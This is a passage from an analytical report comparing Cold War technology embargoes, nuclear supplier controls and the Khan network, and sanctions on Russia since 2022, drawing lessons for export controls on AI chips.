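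But the embargo clearly made Western technology harder and more expensive for the Soviet Union to get. In the late 1970s the Military Industrial Commission set aside half a billion roubles a year for Western samples and documents, yet it met only about a third of its requirements annually. Buyers in the bulk programme had to pay middlemen and risk losing shipments, as happened with the VAXes. The embargo and the failings of Soviet industry also reinforced each other, because a healthier electronics industry could have replaced more of what the embargo withheld, and unrestricted Western imports could have made up for some of the industry's failings. Most likely, the planned economy created the gap and the embargo made it more expensive to close, but nobody has a reliable way to work out how many years of the lag each caused.

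### The argument over CoCom

CoCom's effect on Soviet technology was hard to measure, so much of the debate over it was about how well the allies cooperated. American officials told the Office of Technology Assessment in 1979 that the committee worked surprisingly well for an informal body. American executives complained that European and Japanese competitors ignored the rules, and French officials accused Britain of the same, but one French official still called CoCom a useful brake.

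Michael Mastanduno argues in *Economic Containment* (1992) that CoCom worked best when it restricted only goods of clear military value and the United States set an example by restraining its own exporters. He thinks CoCom weakened in the 1970s partly because the United States was requesting so many exceptions itself. The National Academies' 1987 study found that CoCom had revived since 1980 but still had serious gaps, and favoured a shorter list that the allies would enforce properly. Officials in the Pentagon's technology security office were fighting that winter to keep the controls broad. Wicken thinks that is why they publicised the Toshiba–Kongsberg case, as proof of what would happen if controls loosened.

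The case supports both sides. Allied enforcement was poor, as the Pentagon maintained. But companies and officials in allied countries were also less willing to follow and enforce rules they regarded as American trade policy, and a longer list of restricted goods would have made them even less willing. Allies make similar complaints in today's disputes over chip equipment.

### Copying a chip and making millions

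Soviet engineers were good at copying chips, and reproduced Intel's 8080 microprocessor so closely that they kept its part number. Yet foreign traders were shipping as many as 100 million finished circuits a year to the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe, which suggests that Soviet factories could not make enough good ones themselves. The Office of the Secretary of Defense saw little wrong with Soviet basic research, but thought the Soviets were weak at turning advanced devices into products that factories could make in quantity.

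Engineers can learn a chip's layout from a single sample, but they learn much less about the sequence of treatments that produced it or how to keep defects rare across millions of copies. Copying also gets harder as chips become more complex. By 1985 American analysts expected copying to fall further behind, because engineers would have to trace hundreds of thousands of connections, work out how they fitted together and then master the manufacturing steps.

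Volume production also keeps a buyer dependent on its suppliers. Soviet chip plants needed hundreds of tons of Western silicon, which they bought openly until 1980 and obtained through diversion after that. Soviet engineers in Leningrad found faults in the propeller machines after delivery, and Toshiba Machine had to send new cutter heads and modified software. The Tokyo court convicted the company for these follow-up shipments.

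The same distinction applies to AI chips. Engineers can study the design of one smuggled H100, but a large training run needs thousands of chips, which only a working factory or continued smuggling can supply. China's own chip production therefore matters a great deal to the current controls.

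## How did nuclear programmes get around supplier controls?

Nuclear programmes got around supplier controls mostly by buying goods that the controls did not list, through trading companies in countries that did not check. Pakistan, Iran and North Korea all built plants for enriching uranium this way. The controls raised their costs and probably delayed them by some years, but stopped none of the three. Even so, far fewer countries have tried to build a bomb than could have, and politics explains this more than the supply of parts does.

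### What a centrifuge programme has to buy

A nuclear weapon needs either plutonium, which comes from reactors, or highly enriched uranium. Less than 1% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain an explosion, and weapon designers want about 90%. The usual way to enrich uranium that far is with gas centrifuges, cylinders whose rotors spin uranium gas at several hundred metres a second. The heavier atoms drift towards the wall, which leaves the gas near the middle slightly richer in uranium-235. One centrifuge achieves very little, so engineers pipe thousands together.

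Centrifuge output is measured in separative work units (SWU). Albright, Stricker and Wood estimate in *Future World of Illicit Nuclear Trade* (2013) that one bomb takes about 25 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium, or roughly 5,000 SWU. Pakistan's first centrifuge model produced 1.5 to 2 SWU a year, so a plant making one bomb a year would need about 2,500 to 3,300 centrifuges. Each centrifuge in the Pakistani design also has three fast-acting valves, for a total of as many as 10,000.

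The other items to buy include bearings, vacuum pumps, pressure gauges, inverters to control motor speed, and high-strength aluminium or special steel for the rotors. A programme that makes its own rotors also needs precision machine tools. Most of these are dual-use goods with ordinary buyers in industries such as oil and water treatment.

The exporting governments in the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) try to control this trade. The group gives its own history in *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), a document of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites. Seven governments, including the Soviet Union's, founded the group in London in 1975, a year after India exploded a nuclear device. In 1978 the members published a "trigger list" of goods made especially for nuclear use, which they would sell only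 under IAEA inspection. The group was inactive from then until 1991. By that time Iraq had bought unlisted dual-use goods and used them to make listed ones, so the members added a dual-use list in 1992. In 2004 they added a catch-all rule, which lets governments block unlisted goods that may be meant for a weapons programme.

Like CoCom, the NSG has no founding treaty, works by consensus and leaves licensing to national law. But when a member refuses a dual-use sale, it tells the others, which have promised not to approve the same sale without consulting it first.

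### Pakistan buys in pieces

In the mid-1970s A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, returned from the Netherlands with stolen centrifuge designs belonging to Urenco, a European enrichment company. Albright and colleagues think Pakistan's centrifuge programme was making no progress until then. Pakistan still needed the parts, which its agents ordered piecemeal from Western firms.

In 1978 British officials discovered that Pakistan was trying to buy inverters from the British operations of Emerson Electric, an American company. Unlike chip designers today, Pakistan's buyers had no performance limit to stay under, because the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list left out dual-use goods. Britain banned inverter exports and asked other suppliers to do the same, but too late to stop one shipment, according to the National Security Archive (2011), which published the American cables.

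Over the next three years, the United States made about 300 formal diplomatic protests. The replies were polite but not always useful. A West German diplomat was confident that his country's controls were "more than adequate", although Pakistan had already bought a good deal there. Swedish officials worried about how to stop exports of items that were not on any control list. Within a month of the first protests, the CIA warned that Pakistan might soon have the main components it lacked. American officials still thought they could delay the programme and make it more expensive.

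All six cascades, or linked groups of centrifuges, in Pakistan's first plant failed within six months, and Pakistan needed about ten years to get a plant working well enough to supply a weapon. It has kept buying abroad since. The Arms Control Association's *Pakistani Man Indicted for Smuggling* (2025) reports that in March 2025 American prosecutors charged a Pakistani-Canadian man with running a network that exported sensitive technology to Pakistan's nuclear and missile programmes.

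### The Khan network

Khan later used his buying network to sell nuclear technology. Daniel Salisbury's *AQ Khan Redux?* (RUSI, 2023) describes three known customers. Iran received drawings and sample centrifuges in the late 1980s. North Korea received about two dozen machines and some measuring equipment around 2000. Libya ordered a complete plant of 10,000 centrifuges, which needed about a million parts. Khan's associates also supplied uranium gas and a weapon design.

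Most of what is known about the middlemen comes from a report by Malaysia's Inspector General of Police (2004), based largely on interviews with B. S. A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai. Tahir had got to know Khan while selling air conditioners to Khan's laboratory. He said that in 1994 or 1995 he shipped two containers of used Pakistani centrifuges to Iran, and that an Iranian paid for them with two briefcases containing about $3 million in cash.

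For the Libyan order, Tahir placed a contract worth 13 million ringgit (about $3.4 million) with SCOPE, a Malaysian engineering firm with about 30 permanent staff. The staff believed they were making parts for the oil and gas industry. Urs Tinner, a Swiss consultant Tahir had sent, imported the machine tools, took back each drawing as soon as a part was finished and wiped the files from the factory's computer. He said he was protecting trade secrets. SCOPE bought 300 tonnes of aluminium from a German company's subsidiary in Singapore. The police report says the metal was not controlled, but the Institute for Science and International Security's *A Selection of Internal Bikar Metal Asia Invoices, Delivery Notices, and Facsimiles* says some of the goods were on international dual-use lists.

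SCOPE was one of about half a dozen important workshops. A Turkish engineer supplied electrical cabinets, machines for a workshop in Libya came from Spain and Italy, and a South African branch built the system for running 1,000 of the centrifuges, according to the Los Angeles Times' *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network*. No country's licensing officials could see more than a fragment of the supply chain. Malaysian nuclear experts who examined photographs of SCOPE's parts could not say for certain that the parts were for a centrifuge.

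SCOPE sent four consignments to a trading company in Dubai between December 2002 and August 2003. Tahir loaded the last one onto a German ship, the BBC China, bound for Libya. On 4 October 2003, American and Italian officials diverted the ship to Taranto, Italy, and removed five containers holding 2,208 centrifuge casings, enough for about a fifth of the planned plant. Libya renounced its weapons programme two months later, and Khan confessed on Pakistani television early in 2004.

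Export licensing contributed very little to this success. Western intelligence had informers inside the network and knew which containers to remove. Tahir claimed that a Turkish supplier's goods on the same ship still reached Libya, and that he sent another shipment through Dubai two weeks later without trouble.

Few members of A.Q. Khan's network were punished severely. Mark Fitzpatrick, a former State Department official, told a House Committee on Foreign Affairs hearing, *A.Q. Khan's Nuclear Wal-Mart* (2007), that only a handful of about 40 known associates were in prison. He called the history of the controls "a game of catch-up", with regulators closing each gap after somebody had used it.

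### Iran and North Korea as buyers

Khan gave Iran and North Korea a start, but both did most of their later buying themselves. Fitzpatrick judged in 2007 that Iran's procurement structure was at least as large as Khan's had been. In the kind of structure Albright and colleagues describe, the nuclear programme draws up a list of goods, and a state procurement body passes it to a domestic trading company. That company hires another one abroad, which places the order with a manufacturer who thinks the customer is civilian. Their study includes a photograph of pressure gauges made by MKS in Iran's centrifuge plant.

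North Korea's known purchases and attempted purchases in the 2000s covered nearly everything a centrifuge plant needs, from ring magnets and epoxy resin to vacuum pumps. They also included a rotor-forming machine and computer-controlled machine tools, which would let North Korea make its own parts. Iran and North Korea both acquired the same computerised control equipment. Petrochemical plants also use this equipment, which probably gave Iran, with its large petrochemical industry, a better cover story than North Korea had.

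The UN Security Council imposed sanctions on North Korea and Iran in 2006, but both kept expanding their nuclear programmes. An American scientist who visited a North Korean enrichment plant in 2010 saw what appeared to be about 2,000 working centrifuges. By 2023 Iran had developed at least ten centrifuge models. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants in June 2025, which suggests that by then they expected little from supply controls.

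Outsiders now have less information about North Korea's sanctions evasion. A UN panel of experts had reported on it since 2009, but Russia vetoed the panel's renewal in March 2024. Eleven governments have since set up their own monitoring team, without Russia or China.

### How much delay did the controls cause?

Albright and colleagues collected the time that various countries took. Their milestones differ, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

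| Country | Outside help | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | Captured German and Austrian engineers | Almost 15 years to a large plant |
| United States and West Germany | An engineer from the Soviet programme | About 7 to 10 years to demonstration cascades |
| Pakistan | Stolen designs, European suppliers | About 10 years to a working plant |
| Iraq | Three or four German specialists | On course for a plant in 7 to 10 years, never finished |
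| Brazil | German specialists | Over 10 years to a plant of 1,000 machines |
| Iran | The Khan network | From 1985 to the early 2000s |
| Sweden | Little | Cancelled after 10 years without a working prototype |

It is hard to conclude from these figures that the controls caused a long delay. The American and West German programmes, and most of the Swedish one, took place before the NSG had published any controls, yet each either took about as long as Pakistan's or failed. Pakistan was much less industrialised, so perhaps it would have been quicker with free access to suppliers, but it also had stolen designs.

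Much of the delay came from inside the programmes. Iraqi workers left windows open, and sand blew into the machines for forming rotors. Iranian technicians handled parts with bare hands, which left corrosive residues. Iran also lost time by turning down part of what Khan's network offered in 1987. Much of Libya's equipment barely left its packing crates.

Hufbauer and colleagues think that denial delayed several programmes by years. This is still plausible, since buyers had to go through middlemen, accept second-hand machines and replace bad parts. But no one has worked out how much of the delay came from denial and how much from the programmes' inexperience.

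### Could they have managed without imports?

The nuclear engineer R. Scott Kemp argues in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) that controls can no longer prevent a country from enriching uranium. The basic centrifuge dates from the 1960s, and he thinks nearly all states could now build it without foreign help or materials that suppliers can control. His evidence is the history of about 20 national programmes and formerly secret American and British studies. Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, writes in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* that 13 of the 20 states in Kemp's survey managed without outside help.

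In an MIT News *3 Questions* interview, Kemp says that the technical barrier disappeared during the 1970s and 1980s. He says running a research programme is still hard, and that this is why Libya and possibly Iraq failed. He would keep the controls because they force a country to solve problems by itself, which takes time, and make high-performance machines harder to build.

Albright and colleagues had already criticised an earlier version of this argument, saying it understated the engineering difficulty and the foreign help that several programmes received. All the centrifuges they list from developing countries relied on foreign goods. They also think a simple machine is a poor way to avoid imports. If each centrifuge produced 0.5 SWU a year, about the output of the early Soviet design, a country would need 10,000 centrifuges and 30,000 fast-acting valves to make one bomb a year, and every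 rotor would still have to be a precision part.

Albright and colleagues have the stronger case on what developing countries have actually done. But countries often import parts they could make themselves because imports are cheaper and more reliable, so heavy buying doesn't prove that they had no alternative. Kemp's claim is about what a determined government could do if it had to. The trend supports that claim, because the basic design has not changed in half a century while ordinary manufacturing has improved almost everywhere.

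### The countries that never tried

Many countries could build centrifuges, but few have built bombs. Nearly a dozen countries began weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, but only a couple have since, according to *Nicholas Miller*, a Brown University profile of the political scientist. Miller attributes the decline to the threat of American sanctions, which Congress made credible in the late 1970s.

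*The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller, 2014) analyses countries around the world from 1950 to 2000, and looks closely at South Korea and Taiwan. It finds that the threat of US sanctions deterred countries from starting a nuclear programme if they depended on the United States for trade or protection. The governments that went ahead were mostly isolated and had little to lose, so the sanctions Washington imposed usually failed. The same selection effect occurs in sanctions generally. Miller's thesis, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation* (2014), adds the exception that a threat can stop a programme already under way if the country is dependent and had underestimated the risk of sanctions.

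The finding is a correlation, and there are other explanations for it. Countries that depend on the United States often have its military protection too, so they have less need for a bomb. Jenkins gives more weight to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members benefit from knowing that their neighbours are also forgoing nuclear weapons.

Kemp and Miller both think that motives now matter more than access to parts, and Kemp cites ties with the United States as a reason for restraint. Their dates are also consistent. If the technical barrier fell in the 1970s and 1980s, just as new programmes became rare, a shortage of equipment can't explain why they became rare.

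They conflict over detection. Washington can punish only a programme it knows about, and Kemp argues that a small centrifuge plant is extremely hard to find. A government that expected to hide its programme until it had a weapon would have less reason to fear sanctions. But foreign purchases have often revealed programmes, as Pakistan's orders for inverters did. Supplier controls are therefore useful partly because they give officials a reason to look at suspicious orders, even when the controls can't stop them all. A country that made everything at home, as Kemp thinks many could, would place no foreign orders for officials to notice.

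### A few thousand machines, once

Centrifuges are hard to restrict through supplier controls because a bomb programme needs so few of them. A few thousand can enrich enough uranium for a bomb a year. They can also last a long time: after its first plants, the Soviet Union developed simple machines that lasted around 20 years. Once a smuggling network has delivered a plant, the buyer needs little more than spare parts and uranium. Workshops like SCOPE can also make many of the components, whereas no small factory could make an H100.

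A developer at the frontier of AI needs more compute for each generation of models. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that GPT-4 used about 10,000 times as much as GPT-2. He thought another increase of the same size was possible by 2030, which would take tens of millions of H100-equivalents. A smuggler supplying such a developer would have to bring in increasingly large shipments, and would have fewer sources than a nuclear smuggler. Belfield counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each dual-use good on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list, but only one to three companies at many steps of the AI supply chain.

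Chip controls have the advantage over nuclear supplier controls only while the aim is to keep a rival behind an advancing frontier. If AI development is halted, a violator can collect chips slowly until it has enough. The number it needs also falls as training methods improve, whereas the amount of uranium needed for a bomb has a physical minimum.

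## How far did export controls cut Russia's supply of Western components?

Through 2023, export controls cut Russia's imports of the goods they covered by about a quarter, compared with what Russia would probably have bought without them. They had much less effect on the small group of components that Russian weapons makers needed most. Other estimates range from 2% to more than half, largely because researchers used different records and baselines.

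### The controls of 2022

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the European Union, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and several others banned many exports to Russia. Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Trade Sanctions* that the bans eventually covered 36% of Russia's pre-war imports by value. Nearly two-thirds of the bans came in the first few months. Besides weapons, they covered aircraft parts, oil-refining equipment, laptops and luxury cars. The EU alone had listed more than 2,100 product categories by December 2025, according to Lefebvre (2026) in *The Cost of EU Export Bans to Russia and Their Circumvention*.

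Officials can't watch thousands of categories equally closely, so the allies agreed on a shorter Common High Priority List, whose items are often called battlefield goods. It had 45 entries in 2023 and now has 50. Each entry is a six-digit customs code, and some codes are very broad. One covers all processors and controllers, including those used in washing machines and missiles.

*Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger and Hilgenstock, 2026) describes the list's six tiers. Integrated circuits make up the top tier because precision weapons need them and Russia makes almost none. The other tiers cover radio and satellite-navigation parts, simpler electronic components, bearings and optics, equipment for making and testing electronics, and computer-controlled machine tools.

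### From the factory to the weapon

Most of these goods now reach Russia by transshipment. *Challenges of Export Controls Enforcement* (Bilousova, Hilgenstock and colleagues, 2024) uses Russian customs records to trace the trade from producer to buyer. The example here is a composite of patterns reported in that paper, not the history of one real chip.

An American company designs a signal-processing chip and has a factory in Malaysia make it. The company sells a batch to a distributor, which stocks parts from many makers. The company often doesn't know who buys from the distributor. The distributor sells a few thousand of the chips to a trading firm in Hong Kong, which says its customers make industrial equipment. If that were true, the sale would be lawful. The distributor can check the firm's name against government blacklists, but a new firm won't be on them.

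The Hong Kong trader knows that the real customer is Russian. American law still applies to the chips, but Hong Kong has not joined the controls, so the local authorities have no reason to stop the sale. The trader sells the chips to an importer in Moscow and may ship them from mainland China. A trader in Turkey could do the same job. Russian customs officers record both where the chips were shipped from and where they were made. The importer is usually not an arms maker, but it resells the chips to one in Russia. Trade statistics don't cover that last sale, and only the two Russian companies know which weapon the chips are for.

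Western governments therefore have the most power over the companies that know the least. The figures from Bilousova and colleagues for battlefield goods in January to October 2023 show how quickly the trade leaves their reach:

| Stage | Share in countries with controls | Largest shares elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Headquarters of the producer | 43.9% | China 41.0% |
| Place of manufacture | 20.9% | China 63.1% |
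| Final seller to Russia | 9.7% | China 38.0%, Hong Kong 30.9%, Turkey 6.9% |
| Last port of shipment | 4.8% | China 53.2%, Hong Kong 22.7%, Turkey 5.3% |

Companies based in countries with controls were responsible for at least 44% of the goods, but customs officers in those countries had a chance to stop less than 5% on the way to Russia. Many of the goods never entered those countries, because Western companies have much of their production done in Asia. Some of this trade was legal, since the controls contain many exemptions.

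Blacklisting traders one at a time does little, because even the largest seller of battlefield goods, a Hong Kong company, accounted for under 2% of the trade. Bilousova and colleagues would put more of the burden on producers, because a chip becomes much harder to trace after its first sale to a distributor. They think producers will take it on only if governments investigate them and impose fines large enough to matter.

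### A 55% fall and a 27% fall

Egorov and colleagues made the most detailed study of how the bans affected Russian imports. They compiled the bans of 35 countries by date and ten-digit product code, which gave about 72,000 banned combinations of product and exporting country. They matched these to Russian customs records of individual shipments from 2019 to 2023, and added data on domestic rail shipments, government contracts and the accounts of more than two million Russian firms.

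A simple comparison of imports before and after the invasion would not isolate the effect of the bans. The war changed what Russia wanted to buy, and many Western companies left Russia voluntarily. Egorov and colleagues therefore used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in a group that a policy affected with the change in a group that it did not. Here the affected group is trade flows that a government banned, such as a certain type of German bearing, and the comparison group is flows that nobody banned. In simplified form, they estimated this equation:

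log(imports) = θ × (banned flow, after the invasion) + product-by-country effect + product-by-quarter effect + country-by-quarter effect

The product-by-country effect accounts for the normal size of each flow. The product-by-quarter effect accounts for changes in demand, since an army that needs more radios will buy more from every country. The country-by-quarter effect accounts for anything that hurt all of a country's trade with Russia, such as payment problems. The remaining term, θ, measures how much further the banned flows fell than the others. The estimate was −0.802, which means the banned flows fell by about 55% relative to the others (e^−0.802 ≈ 0.45).

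Banned trade flows to Russia fell 32% relative to unbanned flows by the second quarter of 2022 and 72% by the end of 2023. The two groups had followed similar paths before the war, which supports the comparison. A second design, based on the date of each ban, gave an average fall of 59%. Excluding quarters in which a flow was zero reduced this estimate to 34%, so much of the effect came from trade that stopped altogether. Some banned trade continued because of exemptions and weak enforcement, and because a ban sometimes covered only part of a product code.

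Russia bought more of the banned products from ten places that stayed on fairly good terms with it, including China, Hong Kong, Turkey, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates. These imports rose by 138% on average in the main estimate by Egorov and colleagues. When they added up imports of each banned product from all countries, they found a net fall of 27%. Rerouting and new suppliers had made up for about half of the loss.

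The 138% rise in purchases from friendly countries did not offset the 55% fall in purchases from countries that banned exports, because it started from a much smaller base. For example, if Russia had originally bought $100 of a product from countries that later banned it and $20 from friendly ones, it would now buy $45 from the first group and $48 from the second. The total of $93 is 23% less than the original $120, which is close to the actual estimate.

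Imports from friendly countries did not begin to rise until a month or two after a ban, perhaps because Russian firms had to search for new sellers. Almost all the increase consisted of goods made outside those countries, and about two-thirds of it came originally from countries that had imposed sanctions.

The 27% estimate is in the middle of a fairly wide range. The estimate based on the dates of the bans was a net fall of 18%, while the one based on export records from Russia's trading partners was a fall of about 39% by the end of 2023.

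### Poorer firms, but enough missiles

The shortages damaged Russian companies. Firms that had imported a product before a government banned it lost about 14% of their revenue, compared with similar firms that had not. Science and technology firms lost more, around 18%. The affected firms also won government contracts worth 31% less, so the Russian state doesn't seem to have rescued them with orders. Their customers and domestic suppliers lost some revenue too. Sales also fell across whole industries that had depended on the banned imports, so competitors did not make up the difference.

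Firms with military contracts suffered about as much as other firms. But Egorov and colleagues found no significant fall in imports of the components that Ukrainian military intelligence lists as critical to Russian weapons. Semiconductor imports rose to about twice their 2021 value.

Soaring demand could hide some of the controls' effect here, since Russia might have bought even more without them. Ukrainian government estimates, cited by Bilousova and colleagues, put Russian missile output at about 50 a month in 2022 and about 115 by the end of 2023. But the controls were meant to leave weapons factories short of parts, and the factories got enough to double their output. The Russian state probably gave weapons factories priority for components and let civilian industry absorb more of the shortage.

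### Why other counts found almost no fall

Bilousova and colleagues found that Russia's imports of battlefield goods in 2023 were only 10% lower than before the controls, using figures from the KSE Institute at the Kyiv School of Economics. Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, counted $12.5 billion of technology goods in 2023, 2% less than in 2021, according to *Russian technology imports at pre-war levels, tougher export controls needed* (Aris, 2024). *Using the Financial System to Enforce Export Controls* (FREE Policy Briefs) gives the same figures for "high-priority items", so the two counts probably cover much the same goods. But the first edition of the KSE Institute's *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*, published in April 2026, reported a fall of more than half (Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock, 2026).

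| Source | Goods | Comparison | Records | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egorov and colleagues | All banned products | After the invasion to end of 2023, relative to products nobody banned | Russian customs | −27% |
| Bilousova and colleagues | 45 battlefield codes | January–October 2023 with January 2021–February 2022 | Russian customs | −10% |
| Bilousova and colleagues | 485 codes for critical components | Same | Russian customs | −29% |
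| Bruegel, in Aris | Technology goods | 2023 with 2021 | Not given | −2% |
| Risinger and colleagues | 50 battlefield codes | Wartime with pre-war average | Trading partners' export reports | More than −50% |

The 27% measures the effect of the controls, while the other figures only compare Russia's spending before and after. If war doubles the demand for a product and controls halve the supply, spending stays the same even though the controls had a large effect. Egorov and colleagues also work with logarithms, so a product worth $1 million counts as much as one worth $1 billion. The dollar totals depend mostly on a few large categories, such as communications equipment and semiconductors, which Russia worked hardest to replace.

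The 10% fall in battlefield goods imports that Bilousova and colleagues report depends on Russia's stockpiling before the invasion. They compare $932 million a month in 2023 with a pre-war average of $1.04 billion, which includes the last quarter of 2021, when Russia imported $1.59 billion a month. Without that quarter, the average would be about $890 million, and imports would have risen by about 5%. Their figures are also slightly inconsistent, since they give a total of $8.77 billion for the ten months of 2023 they cover, which is $877 million a month and would make the fall 16%.

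Russia stopped publishing detailed trade data in 2022, and complete customs records have not been available through unofficial channels since 2023, so later estimates rely on what other countries report sending to Russia. Risinger and colleagues warn that these reports almost certainly miss some of the trade, because exporters have a reason to hide it and the United Arab Emirates reports nothing at this level of detail. KSE Institute's *Official trade statistics may not fully reflect the true volume* (October 2026) compared export statistics with individual import transactions and repeated the warning. The estimated fall of more than half is therefore probably too large. For chips, other countries' reports indicate that Russia never replaced its Dutch suppliers, whereas Russian records for 2023 show semiconductor imports at double their old value.

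If Russia spends 10% less on goods that cost 40% more, it gets 36% fewer of them (0.90 ÷ 1.40 = 0.64). With the same price rise, Bruegel's 2% fall in spending would mean a 30% fall in volume.

### What Russia pays for rerouted goods

Lefebvre compared the prices each exporting country charged Russia and other customers for the same product. By this measure, Russia's import prices had risen by over 20% in 2023, and by 40% for the 50 priority goods. Ukraine's import prices rose by less than 5%, so the war alone doesn't explain Russia's increase.

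Transport and insurance added only about 3% to prices. Goods that seemed to be re-exports were no more expensive than others, and higher demand raised prices only for the priority goods. Lefebvre concludes that prices rose mainly because of market power. They rose most where Russia had lost the most competing suppliers, which let the remaining ones charge more. Emlinger and Lefebvre (2025) point out in *Working Around Sanctions* that some of the new suppliers had been cheaper to begin with, so Russia may also be paying extra for worse goods.

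Egorov and colleagues found no such increase in price per kilogram. But they compared banned products with other products that Russia imports, so they would not have detected an increase that sellers applied to everything they sent to Russia.

Risinger and Hilgenstock report a much larger markup on Chinese goods. By 2025 Russia was paying China about 300% more for battlefield goods than China's other customers were. Russia had already paid extra before the war, and the markup grew as Russia came to rely on China. Yet across all of Russia's suppliers, the markup over world prices stayed below 50% for most of the war. Both figures can be right because they use different benchmarks. They are also sensitive to the method, since a single code can include cheap and expensive versions of a product, and Russia may be buying the expensive ones. Lefebvre's 40% seems a safer guide to how much prices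 rose, though it also relies on average prices within each code.

Machine tools are the only tier of the list in which Russia has increased its imports since the controls began. Before the war, Russia bought most of its machine tools from countries that later joined the controls. It now buys Chinese ones at a markup of nearly 300% because it has almost no alternative.

Lefebvre argues that circumvention should not count as a failure of sanctions, because it is how they put pressure on Russia. That is reasonable if the aim is to make the war more expensive, but less convincing if the aim is to deny Russia the components. They are such a small part of a weapon's cost that having to pay $80 for a $20 chip would probably not stop a missile maker from buying it.

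### Re-exports or new suppliers?

Ito (2026), in *EU's Export Embargoes on Russia*, used annual trade statistics for 2019 to 2024 to examine where Russia's replacement goods came from. The EU's direct exports of listed goods to Russia fell by 73%, and those of high-priority goods fell by 93%. Exports from countries friendly to Russia offset about half of the EU's decline in 2022 and almost all of it in 2023.

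Ito then tested whether the friendly countries were re-exporting EU goods to Russia. If Kazakhstan were re-exporting German bearings, for example, its exports of bearings to Russia should rise when its imports of bearings from the EU do. Ito found a weak version of this pattern in Kazakhstan, Azerbaijan, China, India and Turkey. In most cases, a 1% rise in a country's imports from the EU was associated with a rise of only 0.02% to 0.03% in its exports to Russia. Ito concludes that Russia had mainly switched suppliers and that re-exports of EU goods were limited.

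Egorov and colleagues found nearly the opposite, that rerouting explained almost all of the increase. Part of the disagreement is about definitions, because Ito looked only for goods that left the EU and passed through a third country, which excludes American chips and anything a Western company made in Asia. Ito's test is also weak for large economies such as China, which imports so many European components that the share it sends on to Russia would barely change the totals.

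The Russian customs records are better evidence because they list each shipment's country of origin. Importers had reasons to hide a Western origin, so any errors in the records probably understate rerouting from the West. Recovered weapons also suggest such rerouting. By January 2024, Ukrainian investigators had documented about 2,800 foreign components in Russian weapons, of which 95% came from companies based in countries with controls and only 4% were Chinese.

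### Threatening the banks

Traders are numerous and easy to replace, but they all need banks to move their money. In December 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14114, which allowed the United States to impose secondary sanctions on foreign banks that handled payments for Russia's military industry. A sanctioned bank can lose access to dollars, which is worth far more to most international banks than their Russian business.

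The clearest sign that the American threat worked comes from India. Risinger and colleagues report that in 2023 Russia bought $1 million to $10 million worth of simpler electronic components and similar goods from India each month. The monthly total reached $69 million in June 2024. In July the US Treasury reportedly sent India's banking association a letter warning its members about such payments. Imports still rose to $137 million in August, but fell to $7 million in September. Orders already under way could explain the delay. Risinger and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the American threat and, to a lesser extent, to efforts by India and Russia to balance their trade.

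China reacted much less. Risinger and Hilgenstock found no immediate jump in the markup on Chinese goods after the order, although one would expect sellers to charge more if their banks had become nervous. The markup rose later, but they could not say why. China's share of Russia's battlefield imports was 25–30% before the war and has since stayed around 75–85%.

The threat of secondary sanctions seems to work best on countries that sell Russia little and have a lot to lose. Washington could cut off a large Chinese bank, but that would severely damage US trade with China, and Chinese officials know it. In *China's Support for Russia*, Deryugina and Shepotylo (2026) argue that the EU, which bought about $560 billion of Chinese goods in 2025, should make access to its market depend on China verifiably ending its military-related support for Russia. They accept that China might retaliate.

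### The evidence from 2025 and 2026

Direct exports of battlefield goods to Russia from countries with controls have almost disappeared, and China supplies about three-quarters of the trade that partner countries report. Yet Western components are still found in new Russian weapons. A Ukrainian government database, War & Sanctions' *Foreign components in weapons*, listed 6,377 foreign components from 214 weapons in November 2026. *Officials warn of transshipment risks as strategic tech reaches Russia* (Chuang, 2026) reports that Ukraine found Japanese-made parts in about 90% of the cruise missiles and drones that Russia used in attacks. Most were civilian parts shipped through third countries.

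American chips can also reach the battlefield quickly. YAC News' *U.S. chips made in 2026 found in Russian attack drone* (2026) describes a drone that came down near Kyiv with American chips dated March 2026. The report appeared in late November, so the chips took at most about eight months from factory to battlefield. Finds like this show that Russia can still get the parts, but not how many it gets.

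Penalties for the sellers have been small. Since January 2025, the US Commerce Department has fined six firms a total of $5.6 million over exports to Russia. Russia's imports of battlefield goods in one month of 2023 were worth more than 150 times as much.

### Cheap chips and AI chips

Most of the chips in Russian weapons are cheap and ordinary, so several lessons from Russia don't apply to AI chips. If every missile contained a hundred Western chips, Russia's missile output at the end of 2023 would have required fewer than 140,000 chips a year, and the industry sells billions. A trader could supply them in orders worth a few tens of thousands of dollars each, which would look like any other small sale. Ten thousand H100s, at roughly $30,000 each, cost about $300 million. A distributor has much more reason to question an order that large, and far fewer customers could plausibly place one,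 though a buyer that wants only a few hundred chips can still hide among lawful buyers.

The markups also matter more for AI chips. Paying four times the normal price for a missile's electronics hardly changes the missile's cost, but paying four times the normal price for those ten thousand H100s would add $900 million.

Other lessons from Russia do apply to AI chips. Pressure on third countries works better when they have little at stake in the trade. A control's average effect can also differ greatly from its effect on the goods that matter most. Russia lost about a quarter of its banned imports overall but kept its missile factories supplied, because it could concentrate its money and intermediaries on a short list of parts. China could concentrate its own on AI chips in the same way.

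## When have controls kept a technology out of reach?

Three cases usually count as successes. Iraq did not rebuild its nuclear, chemical or biological weapons under the UN embargo of 1990 to 2003. Argentina gave up its Condor II ballistic missile in the early 1990s. And nobody has shown that China obtained one of ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest chip features. All three governments went without the technology, but controls on goods were the main reason only in China's case.

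### Iraq: a leaky embargo and no weapons

The UN Security Council banned almost all trade with Iraq in August 1990, four days after Iraqi troops invaded Kuwait. After Iraq's defeat in 1991, the Council kept the ban and said it would last until Iraq gave up its weapons of mass destruction under inspection. The embargo therefore both denied Iraq goods and pressed it to disarm.

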